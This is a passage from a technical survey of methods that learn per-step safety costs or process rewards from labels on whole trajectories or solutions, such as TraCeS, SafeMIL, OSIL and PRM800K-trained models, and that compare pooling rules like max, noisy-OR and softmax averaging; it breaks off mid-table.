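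If a robot collides in 70% of its runs, a good prediction once it has left the depot is 0.7, so the step of leaving gets a cost of 0.7. On a safe run, later steps get negative costs that bring the total back to zero. The expected total therefore equals the true probability of an unsafe run, even though the cost of a single step may be misleading.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 recorded episodes each of highway driving and a robot arm avoiding a hazard. One of their baselines, a classifier close to RLSF's surrogate, adds the estimated probability that a state appears in an unsafe trajectory to the estimated probability that it is the stopping point. Redistributing the cost led to substantially fewer violations than using this classifier on both tasks. The classifier's violation rate also changed more than the method's when they corrupted the driving labels, in one test by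 flipping the labels of 20% of the trajectories. They did not run RLSF itself, which needs an evaluator who can label new trajectories during training.

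## Simulated tasks where the label depends on a budget, an average or the past

A supervisor may tolerate a few small violations in a run and object only when they add up. In simulation, researchers usually express this as a budget rule, which applies constrained reinforcement learning's limit on a policy's average cost to each run separately. Haroon and Fleming compute these labels with the benchmark's cost function, so labelling mistakes don't affect their results.

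Suppose the delivery robot scrapes walls, each scrape costs 1 and the limit is 25. A run with 25 scrapes is safe and a run with 26 is unsafe, so a safe label no longer means that every state in the run was safe. If the network gives every scrape the same score, max pooling predicts the same label for a run with one scrape as for a run with fifty. Noisy-OR predicts more danger from more scrapes, but it can't reproduce a sharp limit. With a score of 0.027 per scrape, it gives a 50% chance of an unsafe label at 25 scrapes, 24% at 10 and only 75% at 50.

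### Learning the costs and the budget together

A pooling rule that matches the budget rule adds up estimated costs $\hat c_t$ and compares the total with an estimated budget $\hat b$:

$$1-P = \sigma\Big(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c_t\Big).$$

The left-hand side is the probability of a safe label, and training fits the costs and the budget together. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) compares its method with a simple network of this kind, called the Cost-Threshold baseline.

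The labels don't determine the costs and the budget separately. If every trajectory has 1,000 steps, adding 0.025 to each step's cost and 25 to the budget leaves every prediction the same. A harmless run then has a total cost of 25, out of a budget of 50. This doesn't matter if the constrained learner uses the learned costs with the learned budget and runs stay at 1,000 steps. But a harmless run of 2,000 steps would use up the whole budget, and halving the budget to 25 would leave a 1,000-step run no room for a single scrape.

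The labels also don't determine the scale of the costs and budget. With a cost of 1 per scrape and a budget of 25.5, the model gives a run with 26 scrapes a 62% chance of an unsafe label. Multiplying the costs and the budget by ten raises this to 99.3% without changing which runs count as unsafe. Training on error-free labels therefore keeps increasing the costs, and their final size depends on when training stops.

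Another weakness is that the gradient of the loss pushes $\hat c_t$ by the same amount, $Y-P$, for every state in the trajectory, so an unsafe label raises the estimated cost of leaving the depot by as much as that of a scrape. The model can learn to tell the two apart only from other trajectories with different numbers of scrapes. It can also stall early in training, as noisy-OR does, if the initial costs add up to far more than the initial budget.

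### Models that remember the run

A network can also take into account what has already happened, so that the twenty-sixth scrape gets a different score from the first. Early and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on numerical ratings of whole runs. They assumed that a rating is the sum of rewards for single steps, and that each reward depends on the current state and on a hidden state that the rater updates while watching:

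$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The hidden state $h$ can stand for something in the environment that the agent's sensors miss, or for the rater's memory and mood. Training fits $R$, $\delta$ and the starting value of $h$ by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual ratings.

Four of their five tasks take place on a small map where the agent gains reward inside a treasure zone. In Timer, the agent loses a point per step in the zone until step 50 and gains a point per step afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the treasure gives no reward until the agent has visited another zone, and in Charger its value grows with the time spent in a charging zone. The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander in which the craft must stay on the pad for 50 steps and then take off and hover. The network's input is only the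 current state, such as the agent's position, so no score for a single state could explain the ratings.

On Key, a network without memory predicted the ratings with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three recurrent networks had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The network that predicted the ratings best read the whole run and predicted only the total. Early and colleagues took the change in its prediction from one step to the next as the step's reward, but the error of these step rewards was 0.010, barely better than the 0.011 of the network without memory. A network that computed a reward at each step and summed them during training had an error of 0.002. Feeding the current state directly into the reward calculation, alongside the memory, lowered the error to 0.001.

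In Lunar Lander, only agents trained on rewards from the last design reliably learned to hover. They even outperformed agents trained with the true reward and true hidden state, perhaps because the learned hidden state was easier to use.

All the raters were programs. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped ratings between trajectories, which keeps the distribution of ratings the same. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the ratings before the best recurrent model did as badly as the memoryless model with unswapped ratings. They acknowledge that exact numerical ratings are far more informative than the feedback people find easy to give, and they leave tests with human raters to future work.

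Later work on safety kept the recurrent memory but replaced the ratings with coarser labels. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) used a recurrent classifier to sort whole trajectories into categories of side effect, such as mild or severe. The classifier gave no scores for single steps, which made it hard to train a policy. The simplest update made every action in a run that looked bad less likely, even if only a short stretch had caused the problem. Low and colleagues found this update noisy and got significantly better results by differentiating through a known model of the environment, which most real tasks lack.

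*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) solved this problem by splitting the prediction into one factor per step. Its scripts labelled runs by averages over recent steps. A simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit, and a ball or car could not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. A run was unsafe if any stretch within it was unsafe, which is the any-unsafe-state rule applied to stretches instead of states. This rule allows violations that are spread out. A ball that leaves the zone for three steps in every twenty never breaks it, though over 500 steps the ball spends 75 outside, three times as many as a budget of 25 would allow.

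Their safety model learned these rules with 97–99% accuracy, but it was trained on about 400,000 labelled trajectories per task, more than any human rater could label, plus labels on parts of those trajectories.

### A product of factors that depend on the past

TraCeS uses the same kind of product and gives it a simpler interpretation. Let $S_t$ be the estimated probability that a run is still acceptable after step $t$. Dividing each of these probabilities by the previous one gives a factor for each step:

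$$q_t = \frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}}, \qquad S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t, \qquad S_0 = 1.$$

The product is exact because every intermediate $S_t$ cancels. A factor near 1 means the step added little risk, and a factor near 0 means the run probably became unacceptable at that step.

This has the same form as noisy-OR with $p_t = 1-q_t$, but $p_t$ is now the chance that the run crosses the line at step $t$, given that it had not crossed it before. This requires no independence assumption, because each factor takes the past into account. However, $p_t$ no longer measures whether a state is dangerous by itself, since the same scrape can have a score of 0 early in a run and 1 later.

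TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible, meaning that once a run has become unacceptable, nothing the agent does afterwards can make it acceptable again. The budget rule satisfies this assumption because costs are never negative. The assumption fails when a supervisor judges a run by its average or forgives a bad start after a good finish.

A recurrent encoder summarises the run so far, and a decoder compares the summaries before and after each step to estimate $\log q_t$. The design keeps $\log q_t$ at or below zero, and Low and colleagues do not let it fall below −7 (a factor of about 0.0009), which keeps long sums stable. They train on the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the label rather than a surrogate loss like RLSF's.

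### From a product to an additive constraint

Suppose the designer wants at least a share $d$ of runs to be acceptable. As with noisy-OR, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Low and colleagues justify the step with Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\prod_t q_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log q_t\Big].$$

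If the right-hand side is at least $\log d$, so is the left-hand side. Setting $\tilde c_t = -\log q_t$ turns the stricter condition into an ordinary constraint:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big] \le -\log d .$$

The designer no longer needs to know the budget of 25 and chooses only $d$, which Low and colleagues set to 0.9. The limit on the surrogate cost is then $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

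The stricter condition can allow far fewer unacceptable runs than the designer intended. Suppose the model's predictions are certain for every run, so that an acceptable run has a cost of 0 and an unacceptable one contains a single step at the cut-off, with a cost of 7. The constraint then allows at most $0.105/7 = 1.5\%$ of runs to be unacceptable, although the designer was willing to accept 10%. If the model instead gives every run a 90% chance of being acceptable, the policy exactly meets the constraint. How cautious the policy becomes therefore depends on the model's confidence and the cut-off, as well as on $d$.

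Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides by $\mathrm{Var}(S_T)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest value that $S_T$ can take. If 5% of runs are unacceptable in the example above, the gap is 0.30 and the bound is about 28,500. They call it a worst-case diagnostic and note that it becomes looser for long runs, but it does show that the gap closes when all runs have similar predictions.

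The extra caution may help in practice. Low and Kumar had used nearly the same inequality, with a target of 90% safe runs, and also trained agents that adjusted the weight on safety using the original constraint. Those agents missed the target on every simulated robot task, while the agents that used the inequality met it. One likely reason is that a run the model classifies as certainly unsafe changes the original constraint by at most 1 but can change the sum of logarithms by much more, so the weight on safety rises faster.

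### TraCeS compared with learners that know more

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks with a budget of 25. A script labelled whole trajectories or their opening parts. PPO-Lagrangian was given the costs. RLSF had to learn the costs but was given the budget, while TraCeS and the Cost-Threshold baseline were given neither. For eight of the tasks, each table cell gives the average return followed by the average cost.

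| Task | Known cost | RLSF | Cost-Threshold | TraCeS | Labels, RLSF | Labels, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
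| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept its average cost under 25 on all twelve tasks, including the four where a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot has to run fast without breaking its limits. The Cost-Threshold baseline stayed under 25 on only five of the twelve, and the learner with known costs on seven, though it missed narrowly on several of the others. RLSF met the limit on seven of the eight tasks where it ran.

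TraCeS's advantage over RLSF is smaller than these counts suggest. TraCeS had a higher return on six of the eight tasks and used fewer labels on six. But RLSF often used very little of the budget, and on Walker2d its return was 27% higher than TraCeS's at almost no cost, though it used nearly three times as many labels. Results also varied widely between training runs for some methods. RLSF's average cost of 33.8 on CarCircle1 had a standard deviation of 41.7, so a few bad runs may explain why it went over the budget.

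The poor result of the Cost-Threshold baseline is more surprising, because its formula has the same structure as the rule that produced the labels and should have been able to fit them perfectly. Its training signal is equally strong for every state, which may have made the costs hard to learn. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because TraCeS also chooses which trajectories to label.

TraCeS selects for labelling the runs whose total surrogate cost is most uncertain relative to its size. When Low and colleagues labelled every run instead, returns rose on seven of the twelve tasks, mostly by small amounts, but the average cost on the drone task rose from 13.6 to 32.0.

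TraCeS trains for 90% of runs to stay within the budget, which is also a different target from an average cost below 25. On Walker2d, where the average cost was 24.1, a large share of individual runs could have exceeded 25.

In a small test, a person watched HalfCheetah runs and labelled each one by whether the robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories per training run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF or the Cost-Threshold baseline. But a fall is a single event, so the test doesn't show whether people judge runs by a budget.

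### Where the blame falls

In the examples Low and colleagues plot, the surrogate cost tends to peak close to the step where the true running total first crosses 25. It is also higher in a five-step window around the crossing than in the trajectory as a whole, and lower on steps whose true cost is zero. They take this as evidence that TraCeS locates what caused the rejection.

Suppose the budget is 2 and the delivery robot scrapes a wall at steps one, two and four.

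| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct label for the run so far | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Correct factor $q_t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | hardly matters |
| Surrogate cost, with the cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | hardly matters |

All three scrapes are equally bad, but only the last one gets a cost. A perfect TraCeS model would mark the step that exhausts the budget and none of the violations before it. It would also pass both of Low and colleagues' numerical checks, because the total can only cross the limit on a step with a positive true cost.

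Locating even this step requires suitable labels. If the supervisor labels only complete runs, a model that places the drop before step four will mislabel safe runs that begin the same way and contain only two scrapes, but a model that places it at step five can still predict every label correctly. Labels on the opening parts of runs rule this out. For example, if a run is acceptable after 20 steps and unacceptable after 40, the crossing lies between steps 21 and 40. Low and colleagues allow for such intermediate labels, so labels on complete runs alone might not produce the sharp peaks in their plots.

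A single peak is enough for a learner that only has to keep the run acceptable, because the first 25 scrapes carry no penalty under the budget rule and the surrogate total correctly separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. The peak is much less useful to a designer who wants a list of dangerous states. It also can't support a stricter budget, since the model has learned nothing about the cost of a scrape at a total of 5. Low and colleagues call the scores surrogates for control and don't claim to recover the hidden costs.

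A policy also needs to know how much of the budget it has used. A robot that sees only the wall in front of it can't tell its third scrape from its twenty-sixth. Low and Kumar tested this by hiding the model's summary of the past from the policy and from the networks that estimate future reward and safety. Performance fell on the walker, hopper and car-circling tasks, but the agents still did reasonably well on most tasks, probably because the current state often indicates what came before. For example, a high speed now implies a high speed over the last few steps.

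### Comparing average costs between sets of trajectories

SafeMIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, starts from 50 recorded trajectories labelled non-preferred and 200 unlabelled ones that mix preferred and non-preferred. Both kinds earn a high reward, but only the preferred ones satisfy the safety constraints. The agent learns only from these recordings and receives neither rewards nor costs.

A bag here is a set of $K$ trajectories. Bags drawn from the non-preferred set are negative. A bag drawn from the unlabelled set is positive if at least one of its trajectories is preferred. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories are preferred, this happens with probability

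$$1-(1-\alpha)^K ,$$

because all $K$ independent draws miss the preferred ones with probability $(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability is 0.57 with eight trajectories and 0.9988 with 64.

This looks like standard multiple-instance learning, but the score of a bag $B$ is an average of total costs:

$$\mathrm{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Each estimated cost lies between 0 and 1, and the discount $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later steps slightly less weight. Training compares a non-preferred bag $B_n$ with an unlabelled bag $B_u$ and makes the first score higher:

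$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_n)}+e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_u)}} .$$

This loss does not single out the preferred trajectory in a positive bag. SafeMIL therefore uses mean pooling over trajectories and sums over the states within each one. The "at least one" condition appears only in the argument that the comparison is usually in the right direction.

That argument requires all non-preferred trajectories to have similar costs. Suppose two non-preferred runs cost 100 each, and an unlabelled bag holds a preferred run that costs 10 and a non-preferred run that costs 300. The bag's average cost is 155, which is higher than the non-preferred pair's average of 100. The formula then overstates how often the comparison is correct.

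Averages give a better explanation of why large bags help. If preferred runs cost $C_P$ on average and non-preferred runs $C_N$, the expected difference in average cost per run between the two kinds of bag is $\alpha(C_N-C_P)$, whatever the bag size. On the Swimmer task, the true average costs were 9.9 and 166.6, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the expected difference in true cost would be about 16 per run. Larger bags reduce the random variation around this difference, so the comparison is correct more often. This argument only requires non-preferred runs to have a higher average cost, and their individual costs can vary widely.

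Apart from the discount, the gradient of the loss raises every estimated cost in the non-preferred bag by the same amount and lowers every one in the unlabelled bag by the same amount. A state's cost therefore tends to rise if it is more common in the non-preferred runs than in the unlabelled ones. Leaving the depot is equally common in both, so the increases and decreases cancel. The method still can't distinguish a collision from a harmless halt that always follows it.

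Burnwal and colleagues' tests of segment length fit this reading. SafeMIL uses short segments of each trajectory, five or ten steps long, in bags of 128. Many segments of a bad run are harmless, but averaging over a bag's 640 or 1,280 states works despite them. On Swimmer, safety hardly changed when the researchers cut the segments to a single step. A bag of single steps doesn't show which steps came from the same run, so SafeMIL apparently didn't need that information on Swimmer.

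On Swimmer, with bags of 1, 8, 16, 64 and 128 trajectories, the policy's cost fell as bags grew and then levelled off. On Point Goal, bag size made little difference, though the smallest bags did slightly better.

SafeMIL uses the learned costs to weight whole trajectories, then trains the policy to imitate them with these weights. The table gives each policy's average cost minus that of a learner given the true rewards and costs, so lower is safer. Plain imitation copies all the unlabelled trajectories. T-REX-WBC compares trajectories without grouping them into bags, and weights single steps rather than whole trajectories in the imitation.

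| Task | Plain imitation | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL did best on the three tasks with a speed limit. On Point Circle it was far less safe than T-REX-WBC, and on Point Button it was no safer than plain imitation. Averaging suits a speed limit, since a robot that exceeds it usually does so for much of the trajectory.

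The data were also easier than data labelled with a budget of 25 would be. Burnwal and colleagues took non-preferred runs from the highest-cost quarter of the recordings and preferred runs from the lowest-cost quarter. They left out the middle half, which contains the hardest cases for a supervisor.

### Dropping the bags

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), the follow-up to SafeMIL, fills this gap and does not use bags. Its unlabelled set includes every high-reward trajectory, whatever its cost. OSIL compares one non-preferred trajectory with one unlabelled trajectory at a time and learns costs that give the non-preferred one the higher total. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because an unlabelled trajectory can be as dangerous as a non-preferred one. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds on average, which is also why SafeMIL's bags work.

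OSIL doesn't use bags, so it adds a second loss to make good use of noisy comparisons. This loss gives steps from the same short piece of a run similar internal representations. Removing it made policies less safe overall, though the loss didn't help on Swimmer. Neighbouring steps on a fast run are usually similarly dangerous. The loss would probably help less when a robot touches a small obstacle for a single step, because it makes the representations of the surrounding steps more like that of the contact.

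OSIL trains a second network to predict the total future cost of an action, then trains a policy to imitate the recordings while keeping that prediction low. The learned cost therefore influences which actions the policy takes, instead of only setting how much each recording counts.

Burnwal and colleagues checked the learned costs by running OSIL with the true costs in their place. On the speed-limit tasks, the policies were nearly identical. On Point Circle, the true costs gave better results, and on Point Goal and Point Button, the learned costs gave safe policies that earned less reward. Predicted and true total costs for recorded runs agreed well on Walker2d, Ant and Point Circle, but only partly on the other three tasks. Good agreement on totals does not show that the costs were assigned to the right steps, as Early and colleagues' Key task demonstrated.

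The method depends on what the 50 bad examples cover. On Point Circle, safety declined as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of bad examples from 50 to 5. OSIL still beat the other methods when 20% of the supposedly bad runs were ordinary recordings, but it got worse as that share rose to 50%. Burnwal and colleagues also added low-reward runs to the bad examples on Point Circle and Point Goal, and none of the methods they tried learned a safe policy. A supervisor who marks a run as bad because the robot was slow or got lost would produce similar data.

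## Comparisons of pooling rules where people have marked the errors

In a simulator, the same formula produces the true cost and the labels, so the two always agree. Mathematical solutions and sound recordings allow a different check, because people have marked where the errors or sounds occur. Researchers can hide these marks, train a model on one label per solution or recording, and compare the model's instance scores with the marks.

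### Mathematical solutions as bags

Jia and colleagues ran the most direct test, using language models' step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Each solution is a bag, and its instances are prefixes, each made up of the problem and all the steps up to a certain point. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so a four-step solution that goes wrong at step three has instance labels of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The solution's label is the largest of its instance labels, which is the any-unsafe-state rule with "wrong" in place of "unsafe".

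The training data came from PRM800K, in which human annotators marked the first error in each of about 40,000 solutions. Jia and colleagues labelled a solution wrong if it contained an error and then discarded the marks. They kept 30,000 solutions, half of them wrong, and used them to train Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, once with each pooling rule.

They tested the models on ProcessBench, which has about 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to mathematical olympiads. People have marked the first error in each solution, and the model has to name that step or report that there is no error. If $a$ is its accuracy on wrong solutions and $b$ its accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

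$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that accepts 90% of the correct solutions but finds only 10% of the first errors scores 18%, so a model cannot score well by flagging almost nothing.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that datasets like ProcessBench mark only the first error because it is unclear which steps after it are correct. ProcessBench therefore can't test whether a pooling rule would find a second mistake, such as a robot's second collision in one run.

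### The comparison on PRM800K

Jia and colleagues compared the mean of the scores, the mean of the features, attention over features, attention over scores, and the softmax-weighted average at several temperatures. The softmax-weighted average at a temperature of 0.2 (a sharpness of 5) did best, with an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of a model trained with the human marks for every step. Higher and lower temperatures gave worse results. They did not test max, noisy-OR or log-sum-exp.

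The near-match is encouraging, but the comparison favours the softmax-weighted average because its temperature of 0.2 was the best of those tried on ProcessBench itself. The right temperature also varied widely between data sets. Jia and colleagues used 1 for a larger set of solutions and 0.03 for questions from 14 fields such as law and physics.

On the questions from 14 fields, the model trained on solution labels scored 46.0, and the model trained on step labels scored 49.5. Both wrongly flagged an error in about two thirds of the correct solutions. A cost model could therefore come this close to matching step-level supervision and still flag most safe runs.

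The language model had also learned a lot of mathematics before this training. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) prompted a later version of Qwen3-4B to check each step in writing, and it scored 63.8 without any training on the task. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a model on the PRM800K solutions without any labels, using a language model's judgements. The trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors than the language model used as a judge. A network that learns a robot's costs from scratch starts without such knowledge, so it may depend much more on the labels and the pooling rule.

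The solutions were also short, typically under a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues caution that their rule may not work on bags of hundreds or thousands of instances. Prefixes also make averaging easier, because a mistake halfway through a solution makes half the prefixes positive, whereas a brief collision makes only one or a few states unsafe.

### Labels from final answers

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues labelled a solution by whether its final answer was right, which requires no human judgement of the steps. They used Math-Shepherd, a set of 445,000 solutions, and a temperature of 1. With a model of seven billion parameters, the average F1 was 40.2, compared with 19.9 when they simply asked the same language model to find the errors. The results varied greatly with the difficulty of the problems:

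| ProcessBench subset | First errors found | Correct solutions cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, the easiest | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 |
| MATH | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 |

The next-best method that Jia and colleagues trained on this model scored 38.1. They had chosen the temperature using the MATH subset, and the lead was only about one point on the other three subsets. The lead was larger with a smaller language model, 37.6 against 30.9. Even the best of these models missed most first errors on the hardest problems. A cost model with this pattern would rarely penalise safe behaviour but would assign no cost to most violations.

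The drop from 64.3 to 40.2 can't be attributed to final-answer labels alone, because the language model, the training solutions and the temperature also changed. Jia and colleagues separately tested the effect of labelling faulty solutions "correct". This error occurs because a language model sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and it resembles a supervisor overlooking a violation. They replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in the PRM800K data with faulty ones and kept the label "correct". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, although this is in theory the more damaging kind of label error. The test did not cover a supervisor who consistently overlooks one kind of violation.

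### Why max pooling collapsed on prefixes

Jia and colleagues tried max pooling only in an early experiment, on Math-Shepherd with final-answer labels and the larger model. The model came to rely on the last prefix, which contains the whole solution.

Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step four. The correct scores are 0 for the first three prefixes and 1 for the other seven. The collapsed model gives 0 to the first nine prefixes and 1 to the last. The table compares the loss on the label "wrong" for both sets of scores, and for a model that flags every prefix.

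| Pooling rule | Correct scores | Collapsed scores | Every prefix flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-OR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted average, temperature 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted average, temperature 1 | 0.146 | 1.461 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp of scores, $r=5$ | 0.073 | 0.596 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.357 | 2.303 | 0 |

Under max and noisy-OR, the collapsed scores fit the label as well as the correct scores do. If the model also gives every prefix of a correct solution a score of zero, its total loss is zero, so training on the labels doesn't correct the collapse.

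Training probably favours the collapse because the last prefix is the easiest to judge. It includes the final answer, so in a wrong solution it tends to get the highest score and therefore the whole upward push. An earlier prefix gets a push only when it has the highest score, and that push is downwards if the solution is correct. Noisy-OR might collapse in the same way, because once the last prefix scores 0.99, an earlier prefix with a score of 0.10 gets an upward push of at most about 0.001.

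With the softmax-weighted average, the correct scores have a lower loss than the collapsed ones, and the gap is largest at a temperature of 1. But at a high temperature, false alarms also lower the loss. Here, flagging the three sound prefixes would remove the remaining loss of 0.146. The results on Math-Shepherd are consistent with this trade-off. As Jia and colleagues raised the temperature, F1 fell on the easiest problems, where errors are rare, and rose on the two hardest subsets.

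### What the collapse means for cost models

A cost network that takes only the robot's current state and action as input cannot normally collapse in this way. Handing over the parcel looks the same whether or not the robot hit someone earlier, so a high score for it would increase the loss on every safe run. A recurrent network can distinguish the two cases at the last step because it retains information about the collision. A network without memory can also distinguish them if the current state includes a trace of the collision, such as an alarm that stays on afterwards.

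Memory makes a collapse possible but not inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser with max pooling and a recurrent network that could use the whole utterance at every time frame. The recogniser still produced wide peaks that marked where each speech sound began and ended. A plausible reason is that a speech sound is easiest to recognise while it occurs, whereas a wrong solution is easiest to recognise from its final answer. If so, the risk of collapse for an agent is greatest with violations that become obvious only at the end of a run, such as a delivery to the wrong person.

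Even accurate prefix scores must be converted before they can be used as step costs. Every prefix that includes a mistake is positive, so adding up the scores would give the delivery robot a total cost of 3 for a collision at step three of five but only 1 for the same collision at step five. If each step's cost is instead the amount by which it raises the score, as suggested earlier for max, the total is 1 in both cases.

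### Noisy-OR and copied labels on the same benchmark

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, provide the closest evidence on noisy-OR for mathematical solutions. For each step, their model estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that a sound solution goes wrong there, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that the step fixes an earlier mistake. If $g_t$ is the probability that the solution is sound after step $t$, then

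$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Without repair, this becomes $g_T = \prod_t(1-\alpha_t)$. That is the noisy-OR formula with probabilities that depend on the preceding steps, as in TraCeS.

Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K with its step labels, together with a larger number of solutions that had only an overall label. They also tested versions with one kind of label and several rival methods:

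| Method | Labels used | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solution label copied to every step | solutions | 37.6 |
| Break and repair | solutions | 56.2 |
| Break and repair | steps | 58.3 |
| Earlier product model | both | 46.3 |
| Break only, also a product | both | 64.5 |
| Break and repair | both | 65.8 |

The product formula evidently doesn't explain the earlier product model's lower score, because the break-only version uses the same formula and scored 18 points higher. The earlier model learns the position of the first error, while the break-only model learns whether the solution is still sound after each labelled step. The break-only model also compares the network's internal representations before and after the step. Both models learned from step labels, so neither result shows how noisy-OR would do with solution labels alone.

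RLSF, whose surrogate loss essentially copies the solution's label to every step, did worst. On a problem that the language model usually fails, copied labels make even a correct first step look wrong. Break and repair did much better with solution labels alone. When Gan and colleagues also blocked the signal from the solution's label to earlier steps, F1 dropped from 65.8 to 61.8, so the solution labels did help the model judge individual steps.

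Allowing repairs raised F1 by only 1.3 points. Repair matters more if an agent can undo its mistakes and the supervisor judges the final result, because a safe label then doesn't mean every step was safe.

*Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* changes the product in another way. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* connects step scores to the outcome with a function that emphasises the weakest steps, such as the geometric mean. If the step scores are probabilities of being correct, this gives

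$$1-P = \Big(\prod_t (1-p_t)\Big)^{1/T}.$$

For 500 states with a score of 0.01 each, $P$ is 0.01 instead of noisy-OR's 0.993, so length no longer inflates the prediction. A single score of 1 still makes $P$ equal to 1. But in a ten-step run with one score of 0.9 and nine of zero, $P$ is only 0.21, so a brief danger produces a high prediction only if its score is almost 1.

Noisy-OR without step labels has done poorly on sequences of sound. In Wang and colleagues' speech-recognition experiment, which used 206 hours of talks, the error rate on speech sounds was 40.7% for the max model and 91.5% for the noisy-OR model, mostly because of the low scores described earlier. A model that was also given the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%.

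In a second experiment, on traffic and warning sounds, the two rules identified the sounds in a recording almost equally well, with F1 scores of 50.1 for max and 49.6 for noisy-OR. When Wang and colleagues then located the sounds, using the thresholds that worked best for each rule on the test recordings, max scored 45.8 and noisy-OR 40.9. A better threshold therefore recovers some, but not all, of the information in noisy-OR's low scores.

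### Finding errors without a pooling rule

Fan and colleagues replaced pooling with a language model that writes an analysis of a solution, labels each step, and then labels the whole solution. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when the label for the whole solution was correct. An analysis that finds the actual mistake is more likely to lead to the correct label, so the reward indirectly improves the step labels. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

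In a test with a related model, F1 rose by 13.9 points with the written analysis and by only 0.7 points without it. With one weaker model, Fan and colleagues saw something like the collapse of max pooling. The model's accuracy on whole solutions rose quickly, while its F1 for locating errors peaked early and then declined.

The method worked less well on software agents that search the web or use tools. The best of the three models Fan and colleagues tested on these agents located the first error in 49.1% of trajectories, up from 43.7% before training. They suggest that an agent often fails because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so no single step is clearly wrong. Pooling rules have the same problem, since a missing action has no state that a rule could score highly.

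### Five rules on sound recordings

Wang and colleagues also compared five rules on about 50,000 ten-second recordings with labels for 17 traffic and warning sounds. They tested the models on 488 recordings with known start and end times for each sound. The table gives the results for one-second segments. Precision is the share of detections that were right, and recall is the share of a sound's segments that the model detected. The error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of true segments, so a model that detects nothing has an error rate of 100%.

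| Pooling rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error rate |
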